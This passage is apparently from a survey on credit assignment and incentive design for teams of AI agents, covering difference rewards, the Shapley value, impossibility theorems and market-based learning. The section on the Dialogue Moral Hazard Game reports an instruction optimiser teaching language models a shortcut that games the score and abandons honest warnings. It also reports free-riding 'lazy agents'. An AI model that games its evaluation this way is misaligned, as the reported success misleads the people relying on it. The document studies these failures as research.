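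Agents can also fail to reach a good equilibrium because they all react at once. Nine users on the server each have a difference reward of −7. If they all leave, the first to return would get 9, so they may all come back. To reduce such swings, Tumer and Wolpert had the agents in their sensor experiment start learning a few at a time.

### Credit in teams of language models

Developers who train several language models as a team face the same choice of rewards. G is often a single score, such as whether the final answer is correct. The simplest method is the team reward, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding as a recurring failure of this method, in which one agent contributes almost nothing but gets equal credit. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces such "lazy agents"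 to the formula used in training. This differs from moral hazard because a team reward gives an agent no reason to be lazy unless it loses something by working, though it may learn too slowly that working helps.

In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) support this reading with a proof that the team reward G and any reward of the form G − D change an agent's behaviour in the same direction on average. Subtracting D can help only by reducing noise.

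By contrast, rewarding only the agent whose answer the system uses teaches agents to get picked, even when that doesn't help the group. In their example, two agents answer a question and a router picks the first agent's answer 80% of the time. If both answers are correct, the first agent adds nothing, since the second would have done as well, but it still earns an average reward of 0.8.

If noise is the only problem, individual credit should matter more in larger teams, and several experiments suggest that it does. Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams of small Llama models on school mathematics. No reward was clearly better with three agents, but with nine, agents credited for their own contributions learned faster than those given the team reward in a preregistered test (p = 0.000075).

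*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the aristocrat reward to agents that act in turn. It subtracts the team reward expected given what the earlier agents have done, which it estimates with a statistical model rather than by running the task again. In simulations, the plain team reward had slightly less regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) than COSAC in teams of two, about the same in teams of four, and more in teams of ten, where its regret was 0.125 and COSAC's was 0.102.

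The results with real language models are less certain. On ten science questions, a team of four had 17% less regret in training with COSAC than with the best rival method. On Python programming, the reduction was 61%, but it was only borderline significant (p = 0.051), and a single task accounted for 81% of the gain. In 22 of 30 paired runs, COSAC and the team reward ended at the same score.

If a team communicates only in text and the record of a run contains everything that later agents read, a researcher can observe the counterfactual directly by going back to any message, replacing it and letting the rest of the team carry on. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, did this with a team of two. They ranked alternative messages by the results of four continuations each, then compared the ranking with one based on sixteen. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.29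 for a model trained to predict the messages' value. The method is no longer guaranteed to be valid if something outside the record affects what happens next, such as a website that has changed in the meantime.

Chen and colleagues also object to measuring an agent's credit by deleting the agent, because deletion measures the value of having the agent there at all rather than the value of the message it chose. Malenfant's CREDIT algorithm also replays runs, with and without a request for information, but uses the comparison to choose prompts.

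But replays require many extra runs. When Deshmukh and colleagues allowed every method the same number of scored runs, the replay method had the most regret at every team size because it used so many of them on counterfactuals. They were testing a rival's method, so someone else should repeat the comparison.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained a pair of agents in which a "Thinker" sends its reasoning to a "Solver". They credited the Thinker with the pair's score minus the Solver's score alone. In their main comparison, this beat the team reward on a standard mathematics test for all four base models, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On a smaller competition test, one model's score fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. The method also used more computation than the team reward did.

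*Avalon-M1* is the main evidence that teams can do without individual credit. Its organisations have up to nine agents, and access to eight specialists raised the trained model's score on a test of olympiad proofs from 23.8% to 39.0%. But averaged over a range of tests, a single agent allowed to write as much text achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain. All the agents used the same model weights, so whatever one learned was available to all, and training used large batches. Both probably reduced the noise. The paper shows that a team reward can be enough under these conditions, but leaves open whether individual credit would have worked better.

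### The Shapley value

Difference rewards can add up to more or less than the group's gain. If two robots are both needed to move a crate worth 10, each gets 10. If two agents hand in the same correct answer, worth 10, each gets nothing.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always divides the exact total. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the team's value rises when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining. For a team of n agents, this is

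φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include agent i, |S| is the number of agents in the group, and v(S) is what the group achieves without the others. In both examples above, each agent gets 5.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists the attractive properties of this division: agents that contribute equally get equal credit, an agent that makes no difference gets none, and the credits sum to the total. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses the same division to set payments between self-interested language models.

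The calculation soon becomes impractical, because twenty agents can form over a million groups. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) therefore replaces the full average with a difference reward, which compares results after removing one worker at a time. It combines this with a team reward and a reward for using tools correctly. Across four tests of research and question answering, the trained team averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best rival without individual credit. The share of calls to worker agents that made the result worse fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

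A more basic problem with the exact Shapley value is that it isn't factored. Suppose robot A's parcels are now worth 6 and robot B's only 1, while the crate is still worth 10. With both robots at the crate, A gets 5. If A goes back to its parcels while B waits at the crate, A adds 6 to G whether or not B is there, so its Shapley value rises to 6 even though G drops from 10 to 6. Under a difference reward, A's reward would fall from 10 to 6, so A would stay at the crate.

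The trouble comes from judging A partly by what it could do without B. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the Shapley value pushes agents in the right direction if absent agents are assumed to act as they usually do instead of vanishing. A would then be judged with B at the crate, and would stay. But these corrected credits add up to the team's result minus its expected result, which averages zero, so they can be used to train the robots but not to divide the 10 between them.

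## Why can no payment rule meet every reasonable demand at once?

The Shapley value divides a team's earnings exactly but can reward an agent for lowering G. Difference rewards never do that, but they rarely add up to what the team has earned. Holmström (1982) proved a general version of this conflict in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. If effort is a burden to the agents and nobody can observe it, no rule that divides exactly what a team earns will lead every agent to work as hard as is best for the group. Other theorists found similar conflicts in votes, group decisions and sales, where agents hide what they want instead of how hard they work.

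### Dividing what a team earns

Suppose n agents make a joint product whose value Y is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs the agent e²/2. A small increase in an agent's effort raises Y by the same amount and costs about e times that amount, so the group gains from more effort until e reaches 1. Each agent then produces 1 at a cost of 1/2, so the best possible surplus (output minus all costs) is n/2.

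Since nobody can see who did what, an agent's pay sᵢ can depend only on Y. Agent i raises its effort until

sᵢ′(Y) = eᵢ,

where sᵢ′(Y) is the agent's *marginal share*, the part of each extra unit of output that it receives. For every agent to choose an effort of 1, every marginal share must be 1. But budget balance requires the agents' pay to add up to Y at every level of output, so the marginal shares must sum to 1. Only a team of one can meet both conditions.

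If the agents split the output equally, each has a marginal share of 1/n and makes an effort of 1/n. The surplus is then 1 − 1/(2n).

| Agents | Effort each | Surplus | Best possible surplus | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 50 | 2% |

The surplus stays below 1 no matter how many agents join. Unequal percentages are even worse. With two agents, an 80–20 split achieves only 66% of the best surplus.

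Border's notes on the theorem, *Moral hazard in teams*, point out that this argument covers only smooth sharing rules. Rules with jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target, don't work either. Suppose two agents should each make an effort of 1, and one makes only 0.9. Output falls by 0.1, and the agent saves 0.095 in effort costs. Since nobody knows which agent slacked, deterring this requires each agent's pay to fall by at least 0.095, or at least 0.19 in total. But under budget balance, total pay must fall by exactly as much as output, which is only 0.1.

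### An outsider who keeps the difference

Holmström proposes giving up budget balance and bringing in an outside party, whom economists call a *budget breaker*. Suppose the outsider collects the output of a two-agent team, Y, and pays each agent Y − 1. Each agent has a marginal share of 1, so it makes an effort of 1 whatever the other does. Output is 2, each agent receives 1, and nothing is left for the outsider. If output falls to 1.9, each agent receives 0.9 and the outsider keeps 0.1.

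The agents can't keep this remainder themselves. If they split it, an agent that reduced its effort to 0.9 would lose only 0.05 in pay, less than the 0.095 it saved. Holmström suggests that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships, which divide everything among the people who do the work.

But the outsider earns money only when the team does badly. Suppose it secretly offers one agent 0.6 to do nothing. Output falls to 1, both agents' pay falls to zero, and the outsider keeps 1. The idle agent loses 1 in pay but saves 0.5 in effort and collects the bribe, so it gains 0.1. The outsider gains 0.4, and the other agent works for no pay. The economists Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal described this temptation in 1984. A program that destroyed the remainder could not make such a deal, but after a bad month all the agents would gain by agreeing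 to switch it off.

The theorem also has exceptions. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that Holmström's remedy works for agents that care only about their average pay, but not in general for agents that dislike risk. For risk-averse agents, a different solution is possible, which Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract. When output is low, it punishes all the agents except one, chosen at random, who receives the others' money. The budget balances, and the gamble deters the agents more than its average loss would suggest.

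Better measurement can also help. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, efficient effort and budget balance are almost always compatible if output has enough separate dimensions, such as speed, accuracy and cost. The condition is

(a₁ + … + aₙ)/(n − 1) < m,

where aᵢ is the number of dimensions in agent i's choice of action and m is the number of dimensions in the output. If each agent chooses only how hard to work, a team of three or more needs two measures and a team of two needs three. When the condition holds, a shortfall almost always clears at least one agent, because that agent could not have caused this particular pattern by itself. It can then receive the fines that the others pay.

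### Choosing without payments

Agents may also have to report what they want so that the group can make a decision. Suppose five agents vote on which of three file formats to adopt, and format A wins any tie. Two agents like A best and two like B best. The fifth prefers C, then B, then A. If they all vote honestly, A ties with B and wins, which is the fifth agent's worst outcome. If the fifth agent votes for B instead, B wins, and the agent gets its second choice.

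In the early 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the voting system can't eliminate this problem. If agents may rank the options in any order and there are no payments, no rule can meet all of these demands:

- At least three of the options are able to win.
- No agent can ever gain by misreporting its ranking, whatever the others report.
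- No agent is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins.

With only two options, a majority vote meets the last two demands. Choosing the median also meets them when the options lie along a scale and each agent likes an option less the further it is from that agent's ideal. For example, if three agents want time limits of 10, 20 and 60 seconds, the median is 20. The agent that wants 60 gains nothing by claiming 600, because the median is still 20. Claiming 5 would only lower the limit to 10.

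### Paying for the harm to others

Payments offer another way to get honest reports. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a method now called the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, in work that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates to 1961–1973. The group chooses the option with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others.

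Suppose plan X is worth 6 to agent A, while plan Y is worth 3 to agent B and 2 to agent C. The group chooses X, because 6 is more than 5. Without A, the group would have chosen Y, which is worth 5 to B and C combined, so A pays 5 and keeps a net gain of 1. B and C pay nothing, because X would still win if either one were absent.

A can't lower its payment of 5 by claiming a smaller value, since that amount depends only on the reports of B and C. If A claimed 4, the group would choose Y and A would get nothing. If X were really worth 4 to A, claiming 6 would get X chosen, but A would pay 5 for something worth 4. The auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid is a special case of the VCG mechanism. An agent's final payoff has the same form as a difference reward, which is the total value of the decision minus what the others would have had without the agent.

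But someone has to receive the 5 that A pays. If B and C split it, B can claim that Y is worth 3.9 to it instead of 3. X still wins, but A now pays 5.9, so B's half rises from 2.50 to 2.95.

The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if agents can have any values, no payment rule, however it refunds the money it collects, can always choose the best option, make honesty each agent's best strategy whatever the others report, and balance the budget.

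Suppose two agents, A and B, must decide whether to launch a project. Each values it at +1 or −1, among other possibilities, and they should launch it only if the total is positive. Green and Laffont showed that a rule meeting the first two demands must pay each agent the other's value from the decision, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. This amount is h(b) for A, where b is B's report, and k(a) for B, where a is A's report.

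| A's value | B's value | Launch? | Total payments to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | Yes | 2 + h(+1) + k(+1) |
| −1 | −1 | No | h(−1) + k(−1) |
| +1 | −1 | No | h(−1) + k(+1) |
| −1 | +1 | No | h(+1) + k(−1) |

The project brings in no cash, so a balanced budget would make every total zero. But the totals can't all be zero, because the top two add up to 2 more than the bottom two when the same four amounts appear in both pairs.

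The conflict disappears if honesty only has to be each agent's best choice on average, assuming that the other agents are honest too and that everyone knows how likely different values are. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, showed in 1979 that a balanced rule can then choose the best option. But some agents may expect to lose from such a rule and would refuse to take part if they could.

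### A buyer and a seller

Voluntary participation is essential in a market, where an agent can always walk away. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied the simplest case in 1983, a sale between one seller and one buyer who each know only their own value for the item. When it is uncertain which of them values it more, no rule can meet all four of these demands:

- They trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
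- Each does best on average by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider has to put in money.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the item changed hands whenever the buyer valued it more, the average gain from trade would be 1/6. The VCG mechanism would produce these trades, but it would charge the buyer the seller's value and pay the seller the buyer's value. With a seller's value of 0.3 and a buyer's value of 0.7, the buyer would pay 0.3, the seller would receive 0.7, and an outsider would have to supply the missing 0.4. On average, the subsidy would equal the gain from trade.

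Without a subsidy, the best feasible rule has them trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, about 84% of the maximum. They can achieve this by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4. If b is 0.7 and s is 0.5, the buyer offers 0.55 and the seller asks for about 0.58, so they don't trade even though both could have gained.

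In this equilibrium, 44% of the worthwhile deals fall through, but only 16% of the gains are lost, because the missed deals are the least valuable ones. A fixed price of 1/2, which each side can only accept or reject, achieves 75% of the gains and leaves nothing to haggle over. The loss shrinks quickly as more buyers and sellers join, because each has less influence on the price.

### Where each theorem applies

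| Theorem | Demands that clash | Designed economy | Open market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmström | Efficient hidden effort; pay equal to output | Applies if agents want shares of a fixed pot | Applies when owners split joint earnings |
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Three or more possible winners; honesty always best; no dictator | Does not apply if all agents share one goal | Applies to votes without payments |
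| Green–Laffont | Best decision; honesty always best; balanced budget | Applies only if agents have separate goals and payments must balance | Applies to joint decisions with payments |
| Myerson–Satterthwaite | All worthwhile trades; honesty best on average; voluntary participation; no subsidy | Does not apply if agents must take part or the designer can subsidise them | Applies to bargaining over private values |

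The theorems treat the agents' goals as given, but the designer of a team can choose those goals and so avoid all four conflicts. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that an AI agent's "utility" can be programmed or learned. If every agent wants only to raise G, none has a reason to lie about what it knows. The designer can also create reward points from nothing, and the agents cannot refuse to take part.

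The conflicts return if the agents want something scarce. For example, a designer might reward its agents with shares of a fixed amount of computing time, which they need for their own tasks. The budget then has to balance, because any agent's gain comes out of the others' shares. The designer's freedom also depends on the agents adopting the goals it gives them. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen caution that an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear than a human worker's and depends on its training.

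An open market can still work well, but someone has to decide which demand to relax. For instance, the buyer and seller above give up some worthwhile trades.

### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

The theorems describe agents that maximise their payoffs. Malenfant used the text game described earlier, the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, to test whether language models do this. The game is a version of Holmström's team problem. In the two-player version, each agent must choose between options whose values it can see, such as A for 13, C for 8, B for 6 and D for 2. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. If A is unsafe, the right choice is C, the most valuable of the safe options.

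Each agent starts by either answering its easy question, which earns 0.35, or making a *query*, which costs k (normally 0.10) and reveals the unsafe option in its partner's list. An agent that made a query can then post an anonymous warning. Finally, both agents choose from their own lists. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing correctly, and both earn another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

The payoffs below, with the first agent's listed first, apply if every query leads to a correct warning and agents choose correctly with a warning but wrongly without one.

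| | Second agent makes a query | Second agent answers its question |
|---|---|---|
| First agent makes a query | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| First agent answers its question | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both agents make queries and a worse one in which neither does. An agent should make a query only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will. Novikov describes two ways to judge such a game, by its best equilibrium or by its worst. These payoffs are good incentives by the first standard, but by the second they guarantee each agent only 0.35.

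If both agents make queries, each gets 0.65 − k, but either could get 0.50 by answering its own question instead. Mutual help is therefore an equilibrium only if the cost k is at most 0.15, although it makes both agents better off until k reaches 0.30. When k is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game has the conflict that Holmström described.

### Which models followed their payoffs?

In the version with a scripted partner, a model that maximises its payoff should switch to helping when its share of the team's reward, α, reaches 0.35 + k.

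Each of five models made 3,015 decisions, covering 67 combinations of α and k. In 1,395 of these decisions, the model would lose by helping. All five nearly always answered questions about the payoffs correctly.

| Model | Average error in switching point | Helped at a private loss | Helped just below the boundary | Helped exactly at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 0% | 68.9% |
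| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No switch | 70.2% | 66.9% | 79.3% |
| Fable 5 | No switch | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

Sol's error is smaller than that of Nemotron, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, because the two models handled ties differently. At the boundary, both actions pay the same, so theory makes no prediction. Sol usually helped there and Nemotron rarely did, which moved their estimated switching points in opposite directions. The tested shares near the boundary were 0.05 apart, and the estimates lie between them. Neither model ever helped at a loss, so both followed their payoffs almost perfectly.

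The small error for Opus 4.8 is more misleading because, although Opus switched close to the boundary, it helped in nearly half of the cases where helping left it worse off. Oddly, it helped less often when the loss was only 0.05 than when it was larger. In its written reasons, it sometimes calculated the loss correctly but chose to prevent the unsafe outcome anyway. Fable 5 gave similar reasons, once writing, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." These reasons are consistent with the models' choices but may not be what caused them.

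In the full game without scripts, the same models behaved differently. At the normal cost of 0.10, Sol always made queries and its teams always succeeded. Opus succeeded in 77.8% of games and Muse in 22.2%. Fable made queries only 26.7% of the time, and its teams never succeeded, even when queries were free. Selfishness doesn't explain all of these results, because about half of Fable's agents and more than half of Muse's failed at some stage to give an answer in the required format.

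Sol also cooperated more than it would in equilibrium. It made queries 77.8% of the time at a cost of 0.20, even though an agent would gain by abandoning a helpful partner at that cost, but only 4.4% of the time at 0.40. Sol may have been trying to maximise the pair's average score, which favours mutual help up to a cost of 0.30.

Larger teams were harder to sustain. Malenfant arranged each team in a ring, with each agent able to warn the next, and paid the team bonus only if everyone chose correctly. In a team of ten, an agent gains from helping only if each of the other nine helps with a probability of about 98.8%. Opus made queries 90.0% of the time in teams of two but only 14.7% of the time in teams of ten, and its teams of six or more never succeeded. Sol made queries 96.0% of the time in teams of ten, but only 68.9% of those teams succeeded. This is close to the 66.5% expected if each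 of ten agents independently had a 96% chance of choosing correctly.

### A shortcut that replaced the warnings

GEPA, the automatic method that raised Muse's team success from 22.2% to 100%, rewrites a model's instructions after reviewing the model's attempts and scores. All three sets of instructions it produced for Muse included a rule to avoid the most valuable option, which was always the unsafe one, and take the next best. Muse's query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

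An agent that guesses correctly earns the game's maximum of 1.00, while honest mutual help earns only 0.55. The guessing agent keeps the 0.35 for its own question and pays nothing for a query.

The shortcut failed when Malenfant changed which option was unsafe. The optimisation had made Muse worse at every version of the task except the one it trained on. With its original instructions, Muse did far better, succeeding 89.1% of the time when the danger was independent of the visible values and 100% when the least valuable option was always unsafe.

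All three sets of instructions for Opus also reached 100% team success in the original game, so that measure alone could not distinguish them. With one set, Opus always made queries and still succeeded every time in the changed versions, while with the other two it relied on the shortcut and failed as Muse had.

A designer can use Holmström's analysis to predict whether an agent will pay for information, but only if the designer knows what information the agent already has. Once an agent has learned to guess the danger, a query is worth less to the team, so a share of the reward that used to be large enough to make the agent pay for the query may no longer be enough.

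### How CREDIT works, and where it falls short

Malenfant designed the CREDIT algorithm to restore the warnings. It still uses GEPA to propose instructions but judges them differently:

1. For each visible situation, CREDIT creates every combination of dangers in which the unsafe option is one of the two most valuable in each agent's list. With two agents, this gives four versions that look identical. No rule based only on the visible values can solve them all.
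2. It plays each version both with and without a query, letting the partner react each time. The value of the query is the resulting gain in the game's score, after subtracting its cost and the forgone reward.
3. An agent gets credit only if it makes the query in all four versions, and the credit is the smallest of the four gains, or zero if any gain is negative.
4. Training proceeds in stages. The agents first learn when to make queries, then how to write correct warnings and how to use them, and finally practise the whole sequence.

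With CREDIT, Muse and Opus always made queries and achieved 100% team success in all three versions of the game. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B succeeded in 42.2% of the original games, compared with 2.9% under GEPA alone. It made queries 99.0% of the time but often failed to use the warnings it received.

The agents may now ask too often. In a version of the task where the least valuable option is always unsafe, the most valuable one is safe and nobody needs a warning. Opus with its original instructions almost never asked in this version and still succeeded every time. After CREDIT training it always asked, which limited its score to 0.55 out of a possible 1.00. Ideally, an agent would ask only when the answer might change its partner's choice.

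The credit formula may also have contributed little. In the final stage, Opus received zero credit in all 32 test situations, because in some versions its partner would have guessed correctly without help. Muse received positive credit in at most 6 of the 32. Training stopped anyway, because the required average score could be reached without any credit. The earlier stages, which taught each step separately, therefore probably contributed more to the successes.

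CREDIT also needs a designer who knows every possible hidden danger and can replay the task under each of them. This is easy in a game with four options per agent. It would be much harder for agents that review a large program, because nobody can list all of the program's possible faults in advance.

### Agents that don't maximise their payoffs

The theorems don't rule out good outcomes among agents that care about more than their own payoff. Suppose each agent in Holmström's team values the others' pay half as much as its own. Under equal sharing, an agent in a team of ten would raise its effort from 0.10 to 0.55, and the team would achieve 80% of its maximum surplus instead of 19%. If the agents valued the others' pay as much as their own, the team would achieve the full surplus with a balanced budget and no outsider.

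Malenfant's results suggest that some models have this tendency, but nobody can rely on it yet. Fable 5 helped in almost every case with a scripted partner, but in only about a quarter of cases in the full game when helping lost it the usual number of points. The losses were also only points in a text, and Fable sometimes dismissed them as synthetic in its written reasons, so a model might be less generous with its owner's money.

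Generosity can also undermine rules that assume selfishness. In the VCG example, plan X was worth 6 to agent A, and plan Y was worth 5 to the others together. If A maximised its own payoff, it would truthfully report 6, and the group would choose X. If A were reluctant to override the others, it might report only 4, and the group would choose Y, which is worth 1 less in total.

An agent's willingness to help at a private loss is useful in a designed economy as long as it serves G, but in an open market it costs the agent's owner money. Fable helped about 95% of the time even when its share of the team's reward was zero. At a query cost of 0.10, each such act would lose its owner 0.45. An owner who noticed could switch to a model like Sol, which stops helping as soon as helping is no longer profitable. If many owners switched, the market would fill with the payoff-maximising agents described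 in the theorems.

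## Can the agents assign the rewards by trading with each other?

A difference reward requires the designer to work out what the group would have achieved without each agent. Nobody in a market has to make this calculation. A baker pays the miller for flour and the miller pays the farmer for grain, so part of what customers spend on bread reaches the farmer. Since the 1980s, some AI researchers have tried to reward the parts of a program in the same way. The designer rewards only the finished result, and the parts transfer reward to one another for the steps that led to it.

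### Holland's bucket brigade

The computer scientist John Holland built this idea into *classifier systems*, programs made of many small rules that communicate through a shared list of messages. Each rule has a condition, a message of its own and a "strength", which serves as its money. The payment scheme is called the *bucket brigade*, because money passes from rule to rule like buckets along a line of people. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, describe how it works:

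1. The program compares the messages on the list with every rule's condition.
2. Each rule that matches makes a bid, whose size depends on its strength.
3. The highest bidders put their messages on the list for the next cycle. Some messages also cause an action, such as moving a robot one step.
4. Each winner pays its bid to the rules that triggered it in the previous cycle.
5. If something useful happens, an outside critic adds strength to the rules that are active at that moment.
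6. Rules that go bankrupt disappear, and new ones with some starting money take their place.

Suppose rule A posts "door ahead" when a robot's camera shows a door. Rule B responds to that message by opening the door, for which the critic pays 100. A bids 30 and B bids 40. B earns 100 and pays its bid of 40 to A, so it gains 60. A receives that 40 and pays its own bid of 30, so it gains 10, even though the critic pays it nothing.

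Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes a serious weakness in the scheme. Some rules grew rich by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves. Suppose a parasite, rule P, posts "door ahead" all the time and bids only 5, and the list has room for its message. When there is a door, A and P both trigger B, which splits its 40 between them. P gains 15. A receives 20 for a message that cost it 30, so it grows weaker and bids less, until other rules crowd it out. Then only P triggers B, which keeps trying to open doors that aren't there and pays P 40 each time.

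B could avoid this by paying only the rules that had helped. But a rule is a tiny fragment of a program, and working out which rules helped is a hard problem. Some researchers gave up on paying individual rules and instead bred whole sets of rules, keeping the sets that performed best. This is similar to a team reward, which depends on how all the agents perform together.

### Baum's Hayek machine

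Holland's system could also create money out of nothing, which risked inflation. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Eric Baum designed a stricter economy, the *Hayek machine*. He named it after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued that prices let people use knowledge that no central planner could collect.

In the Hayek machine, one agent at a time owns the right to act and auctions it. The highest bidder pays its bid to the owner, makes one change to the world, collects any reward and sells the right to the next agent. Money is conserved, so apart from rewards and taxes, an agent can gain only what another agent pays. In Kwee and colleagues' rebuilt version, an agent with wealth above 1,000 can create "children", new agents whose rules are copied, altered or random. The parent gives each child some starting money and receives a share of its later profits.

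Suppose a planner, a coder and a tester bid 20, 50 and 80, and a customer pays 100 for a working program. Nobody owned the job before the planner, so the planner's 20 goes to the system.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Coder | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Tester | 80 | 100 | 20 |

All three profit. Together they gain 80, which is the customer's 100 minus the 20 that went to the system.

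Now suppose the coder's programs work only half the time. The tester pays 80 each time and earns 50 on average, so it eventually goes bankrupt. If the next tester bids 45, the coder pays 50 for a plan and gets only 45 for its work, so it goes bankrupt too. The loss does reach the coder, which caused it, but only after bankrupting a tester whose only mistake was paying too much.

Parasites can't profit as easily here, because each payment goes to a single owner. Suppose a middleman wants to buy the coder's program and sell it on unchanged. The tester already bids 80 for that program, so the middleman has to bid more than 80 to get it and can then sell it for only 80.

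The chain also avoids Holmström's conflict between efficient effort and a balanced budget. In his team, nobody can see who did what, but here each agent can inspect the work so far before buying it, and then owns whatever it is worth. If the coder takes more care and testers bid 10 more as a result, the coder keeps the whole 10. This requires buyers who can tell good work from bad, and steps that follow one another.

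Baum and his colleague Igor Durdanovic tested the machine on Blocks World, a puzzle in which agents have to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time between three other stacks. According to Kwee and colleagues, Baum and Durdanovic reported five rules that together solve the puzzle for stacks of any height.

Kwee and colleagues could reproduce only part of this. When they installed the five rules by hand, the system reached a height of 20 within 800 puzzles and 30 within 1,000. When it had to discover its own rules, it typically reached a height of 5 and then got stuck. Even with the five rules installed, progress slowed once agents could have children, probably because every newborn automatically outbids the established agents. Their version differed from Baum's in a few ways, such as giving a fixed reward instead of one that grew with the task, and these differences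 may explain part of the failure. But the system needed a lot of tuning to stay stable.

The agents did better in a small maze where two positions look identical but require opposite moves. They could store one bit of memory. After about 1,000 attempts, some agents had learned to set the bit before the confusing spot, and later agents used it to choose the right direction. Setting the bit earned no outside reward, so only the later agents' payments made it worthwhile. The population grew to 1,000 or more, but only eight agents were left at the end. They all bid close to 100, the full reward, so competition had removed nearly all the profit.

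### A second-price version

Baum had noticed that each agent would ideally bid the total reward the group can expect if that agent acts now and the best choices follow. Researchers call this number a *Q-value*. If every agent bids its Q-value, the highest bidder is always the right one to act. In the Hayek machine, however, the winner pays its own bid, so an agent that bids its full Q-value makes no profit and has an incentive to bid less.

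Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, instead charge the winner the second-highest bid. Its profit is

r + γ × (highest bid for the next state) − (second-highest bid for the current state),

where r is any reward the action earns directly, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later payments count for less. They prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid its Q-value. In that equilibrium, the group follows the best possible policy, meaning that the right agent acts in every situation.

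The second-price rule unbalances the budget, though. If the best tester bids 80 for a program and the runner-up bids 60, the tester pays 60. But the formula credits the coder with 80, so someone has to supply the other 20. The tester could also create what Chang and colleagues call a market bubble by bidding 1,000. It would still pay only 60, while the coder would receive 1,000 for a program that may be worthless.

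They prevent it by giving every agent at least one exact copy. The best tester's copy also bids 80, so the winner pays 80. The coder receives the same amount, so the budget now balances.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Each agent has one fixed skill and chooses only its bid, so it can't choose to put in less effort. It cares only about its profit from the current transaction, and it can see the full state of the task. There may also be bad equilibria. Suppose two agents value the right to act at 1 and 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first agent wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 for something it values at 2, so it doesn't raise its bid. This remains an equilibrium if we add twins that also bid 0, but Chang and colleagues argue that competition from twins makes agents less likely to learn such bids. If the task has a limited number of steps,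 honest bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly ruling out bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

Chang and colleagues let the agents learn their bids by trial and error to see whether they would find the good equilibrium. In the simplest test, four actions were worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The society with twins learned bids closest to these values and performed best. In another test, the agents earned 0.8 for reaching the far end of a row of six positions and nothing on the way. No society without twins found the best route. With twins, learning was fastest and bids were closest to the Q-values when the buyer paid the seller the second-highest bid.

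When the seller received the highest bid instead, the agents' bids were still close to their Q-values, but the agent that moved the wrong way outbid the one that moved the right way. Small errors can reverse the order of two bids, and only the order decides who acts. In a larger test, the society chose two image operations in a row to straighten distorted pictures of digits. It scored 0.933 on average, where 1 would mean a fixed classifier recognised every digit.

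### Buyers without rivals

An agent with an exact twin pays the full value of whatever it buys, so it makes no profit. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody would enter an agent in such a market or copy an agent only to compete with it. These objections matter when the agents have independent owners, though a single designer could ignore them. The paper therefore returns to auctions in which the winner pays its own bid, and uses agents that are similar but not identical.

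Each agent combines a language model, which does the work and never changes, with a small network that learns to bid. The network estimates the task's value to the agent as the next bid it expects minus the cost of running the model, and bids a fraction of that value. In the most successful method, the agent lowers the fraction after winning an auction and raises it after losing one.

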